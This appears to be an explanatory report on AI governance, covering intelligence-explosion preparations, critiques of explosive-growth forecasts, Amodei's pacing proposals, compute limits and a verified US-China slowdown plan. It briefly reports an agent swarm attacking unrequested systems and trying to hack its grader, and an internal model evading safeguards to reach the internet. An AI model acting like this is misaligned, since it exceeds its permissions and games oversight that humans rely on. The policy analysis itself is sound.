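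**Seizure of power with AI's help.** Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If machines loyal to one person did their jobs, a president, a general or the head of an AI company could seize power with very few supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because AI could take over more easily with help from people who are already powerful. After people seized power this way, nobody else could ask a later superintelligence to restore democracy, since the usurpers would control it. Safeguards are also easier to agree on now. Almost all Americans would probably agree today that no small group should be able to take over their government, but those who later expect to belong to such a group may change their minds.

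One safeguard is to decide in advance what an AI system should refuse to do. For example, a military AI might have instructions to obey both the president and the Constitution. Its developer would have to decide what it should do if the two seemed to conflict, and how sure it must be before disobeying. This safeguard would work only if the developer could make the system follow the rule and someone planning a coup could not retrain it.

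**Claims to resources in space.** These claims may need to be settled while hardly any industry exists in space. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever expanded into space first could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. In principle, less than a minute of the Sun's output could send ten billion one-kilogram probes to other galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. If settlers could easily defend the star systems they reached, the first claims might be permanent.

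Superintelligence could help design fair rules for space, but governments may set the precedents first. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027. Those agreements could last a long time, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has remained almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. They suggest limits that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began or if the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries could also agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System without broad international consent, which would keep the question open until people had better advice. A country with overwhelming power could ignore such a treaty, but a clear violation might persuade others to intervene while they still could. Countries would also give up very little by signing it today, because nobody can launch such probes.

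**The moral status of digital minds.** Superintelligence might be better than people at working out which AI systems, if any, are conscious. However, companies will probably create vast numbers of these systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious, and the companies have reasons to make that harder to find out. Customers want AI companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do, while owners benefit from systems that deny having interests of their own. By the time superintelligence can give advice, whole industries may depend on owning digital minds, which would be another case of the Collingridge dilemma. Its advice may also be unreliable if its developer trained it to deny that AI can suffer.

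Giving digital minds too few rights or too many could be a terrible mistake. They might suffer on an enormous scale if they had no rights, but if each copy had a vote, whichever AI copied itself fastest would win every election. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly want more research, though they also suggest possible rules, such as letting conscious systems refuse tasks for good reasons and banning simulations of living people without their consent. The philosophical theory can probably wait, but lawmakers will need temporary rules, preferably ones they can easily change.

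### What they recommend doing now

Some of the preparations MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend would help with almost any challenge, including those nobody has foreseen. They want developers to build AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and help rivals negotiate, and they want governments to be able to use them. In 2025, British and American civil servants who did sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. Changing security and purchasing rules takes time, and so does learning when to trust AI advice.

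They also propose agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, that would mark the start of the intelligence explosion. Without one, each advance might seem too small to justify emergency measures. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research work in August 2026 suggests that this trigger may be close. A trigger also needs a plan, because otherwise officials would learn that the explosion had started without having a response ready.

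Other recommendations concern who holds power. Governments could spread data centers and chip production across several democracies so that no single country or company controls them all. AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They would have to do this soon, because threatening to leave will have little effect once AI can do their jobs.

One surprising proposal is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers improved algorithms now, AI would have fewer improvements left to find all at once later, so the fastest period of change might be less extreme. But this would leave less time for all other preparations, and nobody could take the better algorithms back if the plan proved to be a mistake.

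Forethought's *Follow our research* lists a July 2026 discussion between MacAskill and Tom Davidson about whether large donors should save their money for the intelligence explosion. The same test applies to donations. A donor who waits may be able to hire millions of AI researchers cheaply, but may by then be unable to use money to change a treaty or determine who runs a government agency.

### Why survival may leave most value unrealized

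Most work on the dangers of AI aims to prevent extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter about as much. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a typical future if it survives is only 10% as good as the best one people could realistically achieve. Removing all risk to survival would make such a future 20 percentage points more likely, a gain of 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best one would add 90% of that value in 80% of cases, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much.

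This result depends mostly on the 10% figure. Someone who thinks a typical surviving future would be 90% as good as possible gets the opposite result, because removing the risk to survival then gains 18% and perfecting the future gains only 8%.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that follows, defends the low figure. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental destruction. The series argues that even this could fall far short of the best future, because a single serious flaw can destroy most of a future's value. Its citizens might mistreat digital minds without realizing it, or stay on one planet when they could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives. *Better Futures* treats value as a product of many factors, so a future that scores perfectly on nine of them and 10% on the tenth is worth only 10%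 of the best.

They also define the value of a future by which gambles on it would be worth taking. The best future is more than twice as good as the common-sense utopia only if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than having the utopia for certain. Many people would find it monstrous to prefer that gamble. These people may be failing to imagine how good the best future could be, but they may also be right that a hundred billion happy people are already most of what matters.

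MacAskill considers the strongest objection to be that nobody knows how to make the distant future better. He thinks people should aim for "viatopia" rather than commit now to one vision of that future. Viatopia is a condition in which the risk of extinction is very low, people with many moral views can flourish, and society makes big decisions thoughtfully while many futures remain possible. It resembles the minimum standard of survival, shared benefits and a real say for everyone, but puts more weight on keeping options open. It also gives people who disagree about the ideal future a common reason to oppose lock-in.

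### Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth

Much of this preparation would be less urgent if no intelligence explosion were coming. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that there is too little evidence that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that seemingly unstoppable growth often slows. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

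He gives several reasons to expect the same of AI:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm is only ten times as fast.
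- Hardware eventually runs into physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that chips give off.
- Ability grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

These are good objections to the view that a machine could become vastly more intelligent than humans within hours. They are weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose model already assumes that ideas get harder to find and whose conservative scenario needs no self-sustaining loop. Enormous numbers of AI researchers, no more intelligent than the best humans, might produce a century of progress in a decade. Thorstad separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims that he thinks deserve serious consideration. But his point about bottlenecks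 does apply to them, for much the same reason as Trammell's.

The evidence of 2026 makes it harder to begin from Thorstad's strong presumption against the singularity hypothesis. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is what one would expect early in an intelligence explosion, though the company's growing use of compute also fits his warning about bottlenecks. But a doubled pace at one company doesn't show that explosive growth would continue through many generations of AI. Thorstad makes the same point in response to Chalmers, who had used Alan Turing's early success with computers as evidence of what intelligence can do. He objects that one observation can't show how the rest of a curve will go.

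His practical advice has held up less well than his argument. He writes that if the danger is far away, later generations will know more and have more money to deal with it, and safety methods designed for today's systems may be useless for theirs. That is a sensible reason to wait if superintelligence is many decades away, but a poor one when many forecasters expect it within a few years.

### AI as a normal technology

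In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason to expect slow change. They argue that even if AI models improve very quickly, society will take decades to absorb them, because companies have to turn a model into useful products and people then have to change how they work. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings and production lines around it. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

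Change is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

Economic figures from 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), reports that he agrees it has been in its effects on work: growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But we can't infer much from these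 figures about what happens next. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the great acceleration only after AI matches human researchers, so both views predict a fairly ordinary economy before then.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against some of the most serious dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use AI without waiting for companies to reorganize. A small group planning a coup would not have to wait either. AI companies are among the fastest adopters, so AI could speed up AI research long before most offices had changed much. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare for such a discontinuity.

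For dangers that do arrive quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and one leak could defeat the plan. They draw on the example of computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, society left access to computers unrestricted, while companies repaired their software faster and paid people to report flaws. Teenagers brought down major websites in the painful early years, but the defenses improved.

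This approach requires little power over AI companies, but it does require a very competent government. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies have to improve their own defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done badly at this, and they think that is why emergency restrictions look so tempting.

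### Preparations worth making on either view

People who disagree about how fast AI will change society can still agree on a good deal of preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor call policies "no regret" if they would help whatever happens, and many of these resemble what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend:

| Preparation | If change is very fast | If change takes decades |
|---|---|---|
| Screen DNA orders; protect hospital computers | Blocks some early attacks | Blocks ordinary criminals and terrorists |
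| Train officials to use and check AI | Lets governments decide sooner | Improves public services |
| Protect whistleblowers; require reports of accidents | Gives early warning of dangerous systems | Shows which products need fixing |
| Limit who can command automated police and armies | Makes a coup harder | Prevents lesser abuses |
| Write rules for digital minds and distant space resources | May prevent a permanent mistake | Probably has little effect for a long time |
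| Release powerful models openly | May arm attackers and make AI harder to control | Increases competition and helps defenders |

The first four are worthwhile on either view. Officials can also use AI badly. New York City, for example, released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Training officials to check AI's answers therefore matters as much as giving them access to it.

Rules for digital minds and space are more like insurance. Suppose a preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm in a very fast transition but do nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of such a transition is above 1%, so even someone who finds Thorstad mostly convincing might pay for it. Open release, by contrast, could do serious harm if the transition is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to change course, but nobody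 can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### If competition decides the outcome

Vinge's argument about competition is a stronger objection to some of these preparations than to others. A country loses nothing to its rivals by protecting its hospitals or training its officials, and may even gain. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive national AI strategy. A country that can absorb a cyberattack or a failed AI system can keep using AI when a more fragile rival has to stop.

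Rights for digital minds and limits on claiming resources in space are more vulnerable, because a country that ignored them might grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that competition will reward whoever has the fewest scruples and push others to lower their standards. They hope rivals will accept limits while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a government values controlling the whole world at 10 points and a secure fifth of the world's power and wealth at 5, because a fifth would already make its people safe and rich. If it has a 20% chance of winning everything, the race is worth 2 points to it, so it should prefer the guaranteed fifth. But once it has won, keeping its promise to share would mean settling for 5 points instead of 10.

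The agreement therefore needs a way to bind the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help enforce it, but each side would then have to trust an AI system that the other might have tampered with.

Whoever wins the race to build superintelligence may still be limited in what they can do with it. A president whose army refuses illegal orders has fewer options than one whose army obeys them, even after winning the race. A company is similarly constrained if its employees can safely report a plot, or if its government has its own experts and computers. These protections have to exist before anyone wins. They would do little good if the winner lost control of its own AI, and a developer in a close race has little time to prevent that.

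## Slowing AI development by company pledge and national law

A developer in a close race can make time for safety by slowing down, but it may fall behind unless its rivals slow down too. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping progress. A company can pledge to pace its own work without anyone's permission, but the pledge doesn't bind other companies. A government can set the pace for every company in its territory, which requires more power but less trust between rivals. In 2026, a leading company adopted pacing as its policy about four months after an open letter on the idea, although the United States still has no law that limits how fast a company may improve its AI.

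### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They see a real risk that automated AI research will push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also write, as Vinge did, that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

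The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, so that people would have the option later. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, which allowed people with different views to sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the plan works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

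In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow down for two reasons. The first was that recursive self-improvement had made AI advance much faster since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

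In 2023 he saw little sense in a slowdown, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He now thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

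His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support within hours, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax.

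The White House chose self-regulation. On September 29, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

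- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) points out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that a vague reference to future laws leaves room for something tougher. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as finished.

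None of the four layers limits how fast a company improves its models, so a company could satisfy every auditor and still race its competitors. But the audits could help a government enforce a speed limit later, because it can't enforce one on a company that no outsider can inspect.

### The law that Amodei proposes

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines an American law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on models whose abilities advance faster than their safety. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

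Vinge's objection to bans is weaker for AI than for most technologies because few companies can train a frontier model. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that these companies need large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. The essay presents domestic regulation as more promising than international restraint, but is fairly pessimistic about both.

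A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, because even an unreleased model can escape its restrictions or help build its successor. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. An assessment does not by itself slow development, and a company that assesses its own model has an interest in reaching a reassuring conclusion. Amodei therefore also wants government agencies, or organizations they license, to test the models.

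**Embedded evaluators** are outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do. They can watch what happens between formal tests and examine training methods as well as finished models. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that embedded evaluators can learn a lot, but also that the company may decide how much of it the public sees.

Evaluators are useful only if they report to someone who can act on their findings. For example, supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

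Amodei wants the government to be able to stop a model's release, and also its internal training or use, if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined procedure would guard against secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, supports this power but expects disputed judgment calls that the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle. An official could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Lifland still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

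A **waiting period** is a required delay between finishing a model and using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first for models with significantly greater abilities, and would let an agency lengthen the delay substantially. He wants to allow ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, while preventing "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

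A waiting period gives people time to test a model before it can influence its successor. It is also fairly easy to enforce, because an evaluator can check dates and records of use without proving how dangerous the model is. But a company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was significant. It could also describe capabilities research as safety work, since the two overlap, as training with human feedback showed.

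**Capability thresholds.** Under the fifth part, companies could not train or use a model above a certain level of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match. This requires a measure of ability, and Parekh writes that Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing perplexity. But perplexity leaves out what a model learns after pretraining, so a threshold based on it alone could let a dangerous model through. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI would also need an adequate measure for their proposal, published the same day as Amodei's essay, to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

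### Limits on research compute and on risk

Regulators could instead limit the inputs to AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) lists several ways to do this and argues that the American government could start with almost no preparation. The simplest would be a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to run existing models for customers.

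A longer-lasting rule might require each company to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including private research on more capable models. Auditors inside the company would check these percentages. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so it would gain little advantage over rivals from that work, and the auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. But if the research turned up ways to make models more capable, everyone would learn those too.

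Cutting research compute slows research by less than one might expect. Suppose a company now spends half its compute on capabilities and has to cut this to 5%. In the model that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, where research compute has the exponent 0.45, a tenfold cut in compute with the same labor leaves progress at

0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35

of its former speed, or about a third. The limit would also weaken over time. If the company's total compute grew nearly fourfold in a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for the past decade, its 5% would soon be as large as almost 20% is today. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure the models' abilities and adjust the shares.

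Another of their options is a waiting period like Amodei's, but much longer. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This would also postpone when an AI could sabotage the research or make the next model loyal to itself.

The most ambitious option is to limit risk directly. The government might require each company to keep the existential risk it causes below 1% a month, where existential risk includes human extinction. Even that figure, which is only an example, would allow about an 11% risk over a year:

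1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114

A company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its work is safe enough, and independent assessors would judge it. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought this would be ideal if governments could run it well. Companies could advance quickly where they could show it was safe, and would have a reason to use safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient.

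The difficulty is running a slowdown well. In December, Lifland disagreed with Amodei's emphasis on capability thresholds, arguing that caps on research compute are more promising and that safety cases are the wrong basis for setting the pace of development at present. Auditors can count a project's chips much more reliably than they can tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance.

### What Anthropic has done by itself

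In his November essay, Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for Congress. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. The company also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model.

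*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Dozens of technical employees have moved from building models to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, including some of the most senior.

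These are experiments rather than permanent commitments, and nobody outside the company can enforce them. But they do put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that it made an expensive accident less likely. We can't tell which from one morning's trading, but the rise is some evidence against the view that slowing down always lowers a company's share price.

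Anthropic is now willing to wait 14 days on its own, but it wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how strong the competitive pressure is.

### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has estimated how long these measures would delay two milestones. The first is the full automation of AI research by an AI as good as the best human researchers, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks.

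Delaying the training run would have a much smaller effect. If all other research continued, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

All these figures are medians from wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A rule with exceptions for small improvements would gain less time. The estimates also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which METR and Tadepalli dispute. If new models help researchers less than the project assumes, making researchers wait for them will also slow progress less.

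A six-week delay can shrink to a few days because the researchers don't stop working. They lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, and researchers get it *w* days late. Their work then falls behind by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If the new model doubles their speed, for example, they could have done 84 days' worth of work at the old speed during those 42 days. Without it they do 42 days' worth. The missing half takes them 21 days once they have the new model. The result for other speeds is:

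| Effect of the new model on research speed | Progress lost if it arrives 42 days late |
|---|---|
| 6% faster | 2.4 days |
| 20% faster | 7 days |
| Twice as fast | 21 days |
| Ten times as fast | 38 days |

The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but in this simple version a loss of two to three days corresponds to a new model that makes research about 5% to 8% faster. The postponed run also makes up some of the delay. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, six weeks of progress cuts it by about 12%, so a run that would have taken 100 days takes about 88.

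A waiting period buys more time because it applies to every new model. Suppose there are six more generations of models, each of which makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and each has to wait 14 days. The total loss is

6 × 14 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 28 days

The loss also grows as progress accelerates. When a new generation takes a year, a 90-day wait leaves researchers with slightly old tools for part of that year. If a generation took a month, they would always work with models three generations old. The rule can therefore act as a speed limit that slows progress most in the fastest part of an intelligence explosion.

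Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right about the six weeks. Going six weeks without a new product is expensive for Anthropic but hardly slows AI progress. The estimate of two to three days also leaves out what the company achieves during the delay. If better security prevents a thief from copying the next model, the delay will have been useful even if it doesn't slow AI progress at all.

### Whether AI should be slowed at all

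Some people reject pacing altogether. Trump has said he will not "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so people who would have been cured may die because of any delay.

How much people lose from a delay in AI development depends on how it is imposed. During a waiting period, a company can still sell its new model to hospitals and drug researchers, because the rule forbids only using the model to improve AI. A rule that reserved 70% of compute for customers might even give them more compute than they have now. Both rules delay the benefits of better models, but people can still use existing ones.

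A five-month delay takes away about 1% of the benefits that AI would provide over the next forty years, if those benefits came at a steady rate. On that simple view, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. Someone who gives more weight to the people who would die during those five months would require a larger reduction. If companies use the time badly, the delay may not reduce the risk.

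Politics may matter more than this arithmetic. The accord reflects the Trump administration's preference for self-regulation, and so far the states have led in regulating AI. But Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, after the midterm elections, and reports growing calls for new restrictions. Amodei wants a federal law to mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, which would protect the stricter state laws if Congress passed a weak law.

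### Antitrust law and the advantage of large companies

If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, they might violate the Sherman Act of 1890, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly could be such an agreement. A good motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected the argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work. In his September essay, Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

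A company that pledges on its own to slow down avoids the antitrust problem, because it has not agreed to anything with a competitor. A law that requires every company to wait also avoids it. The signatories of the White House accord promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is probably less legally risky than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Congress can also make an exception, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that take part in a government-approved voluntary agreement a defense against antitrust claims. A law on AI could include a similar defense.

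Critics also suspect that leading companies want regulation because it will keep out smaller competitors. A new company may not be able to afford the auditors and lawyers that a trillion-dollar company easily can. Anthropic's answer is to exempt small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic framework that would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

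An exemption of this kind protects competition but leaves a safety gap. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations using about a ninth of the compute, and stay below the threshold. Anthropic proposes reviewing the limits every year and eventually basing them on what models can do.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as an attempt to gain protection. A waiting period hurts the company with the best model most, because its competitors have less to gain from using their own. He also argues that AI companies that obey the new law should still face lawsuits over harm they cause by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and regards liability as vital but insufficient. Still, a rule can favor large companies even if the people who proposed it were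 sincere. Legislators could reduce this danger by funding the evaluators through a tax on frontier companies, so that the companies do not choose and pay their own evaluators.

### Whether the measures are too weak

Other critics think that Amodei asks for far too little. In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the slower speed to 85. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would postpone the disaster by 84 days. He calls even this optimistic, because it assumes no progress during the waits. In the example above, allowing for such progress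 reduced the total delay to 28 days.

Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. The principle is hard to dispute, but what it means in practice depends on how competitors would react. Amodei believes that a safety-minded company at the frontier can pull the others toward better practices, and that company would lose some of this influence if it fell behind.

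The proposed law would also provide less time than Amodei says he needs. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the AI Futures Project estimates that his waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by less than half a year. An agency could extend the delay by lengthening the waiting period or blocking particular models, but only if officials were willing to use those powers.

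Lifland thinks the proposals are a step in the right direction and that even a 14-day wait is useful practice. A company that tries one will find out which research teams depend on the newest model and whether it can reliably keep them from using it. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, while Amodei suggests that the right choices could do so much sooner. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so there is no record of how long it takes.

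### Whether slowing down would give China the lead

According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If China did not slow down at all, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up 29% to 83% of that lead.

China would probably slow down somewhat if the United States did. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Lifland and colleagues point out that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If an American delay of five months also set China back by three, the American lead would shrink by only two. But American companies are also trying to make their models harder to steal, and the better they succeed, the less an American slowdown will affect China's progress.

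Amodei would therefore combine pacing with tighter export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz lists three bills in Congress that Amodei supports for this purpose, and agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Export controls could lengthen the lead while pacing reduced it, so the United States might be able to slow down for longer than its present lead alone would allow.

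Lifland doubts that company pledges and national law can provide enough time. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Their disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. If one more year is enough, an American law and strict export controls might provide it. If alignment takes ten years, no lead over China will last that long, and the United States will need China's agreement.

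## A verified international slowdown: the AI 2040 proposal

The most detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents it as a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten explains that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart the United States when doing so benefits them. The story therefore tests whether the deal could survive a selfish rival but leaves out the risk of a careless American president.

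In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles: prevent an intelligence explosion to give people more time, publish nearly all AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the growth in compute reversible in case the deal collapses.

| Year in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
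| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, and training of new models stops for about six months |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a shared limit on AI ability |
| 2033 | Americans begin to receive a dividend of $25,000 a year each |
| Mid-2030s | Developers stop at AI as able as the best human experts |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs |
| 2040 | AIs receive authority over the most dangerous decisions, and superintelligence follows |

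### Counting the chips and pausing training

The deal starts with chips because they are much easier to find than ideas. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design powerful AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and to let the other side's inspectors watch. Each country also declares the chips it already has. Most are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records help find the rest. The project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The countries then move these chips to licensed data centers that the other side can inspect.

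Verification also requires knowing what the chips are doing. Inspectors could use security features inside the chips or attach separate monitoring devices. The project expects developing suitable technology to take one or two years. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises, and each would keep regulating its own companies.

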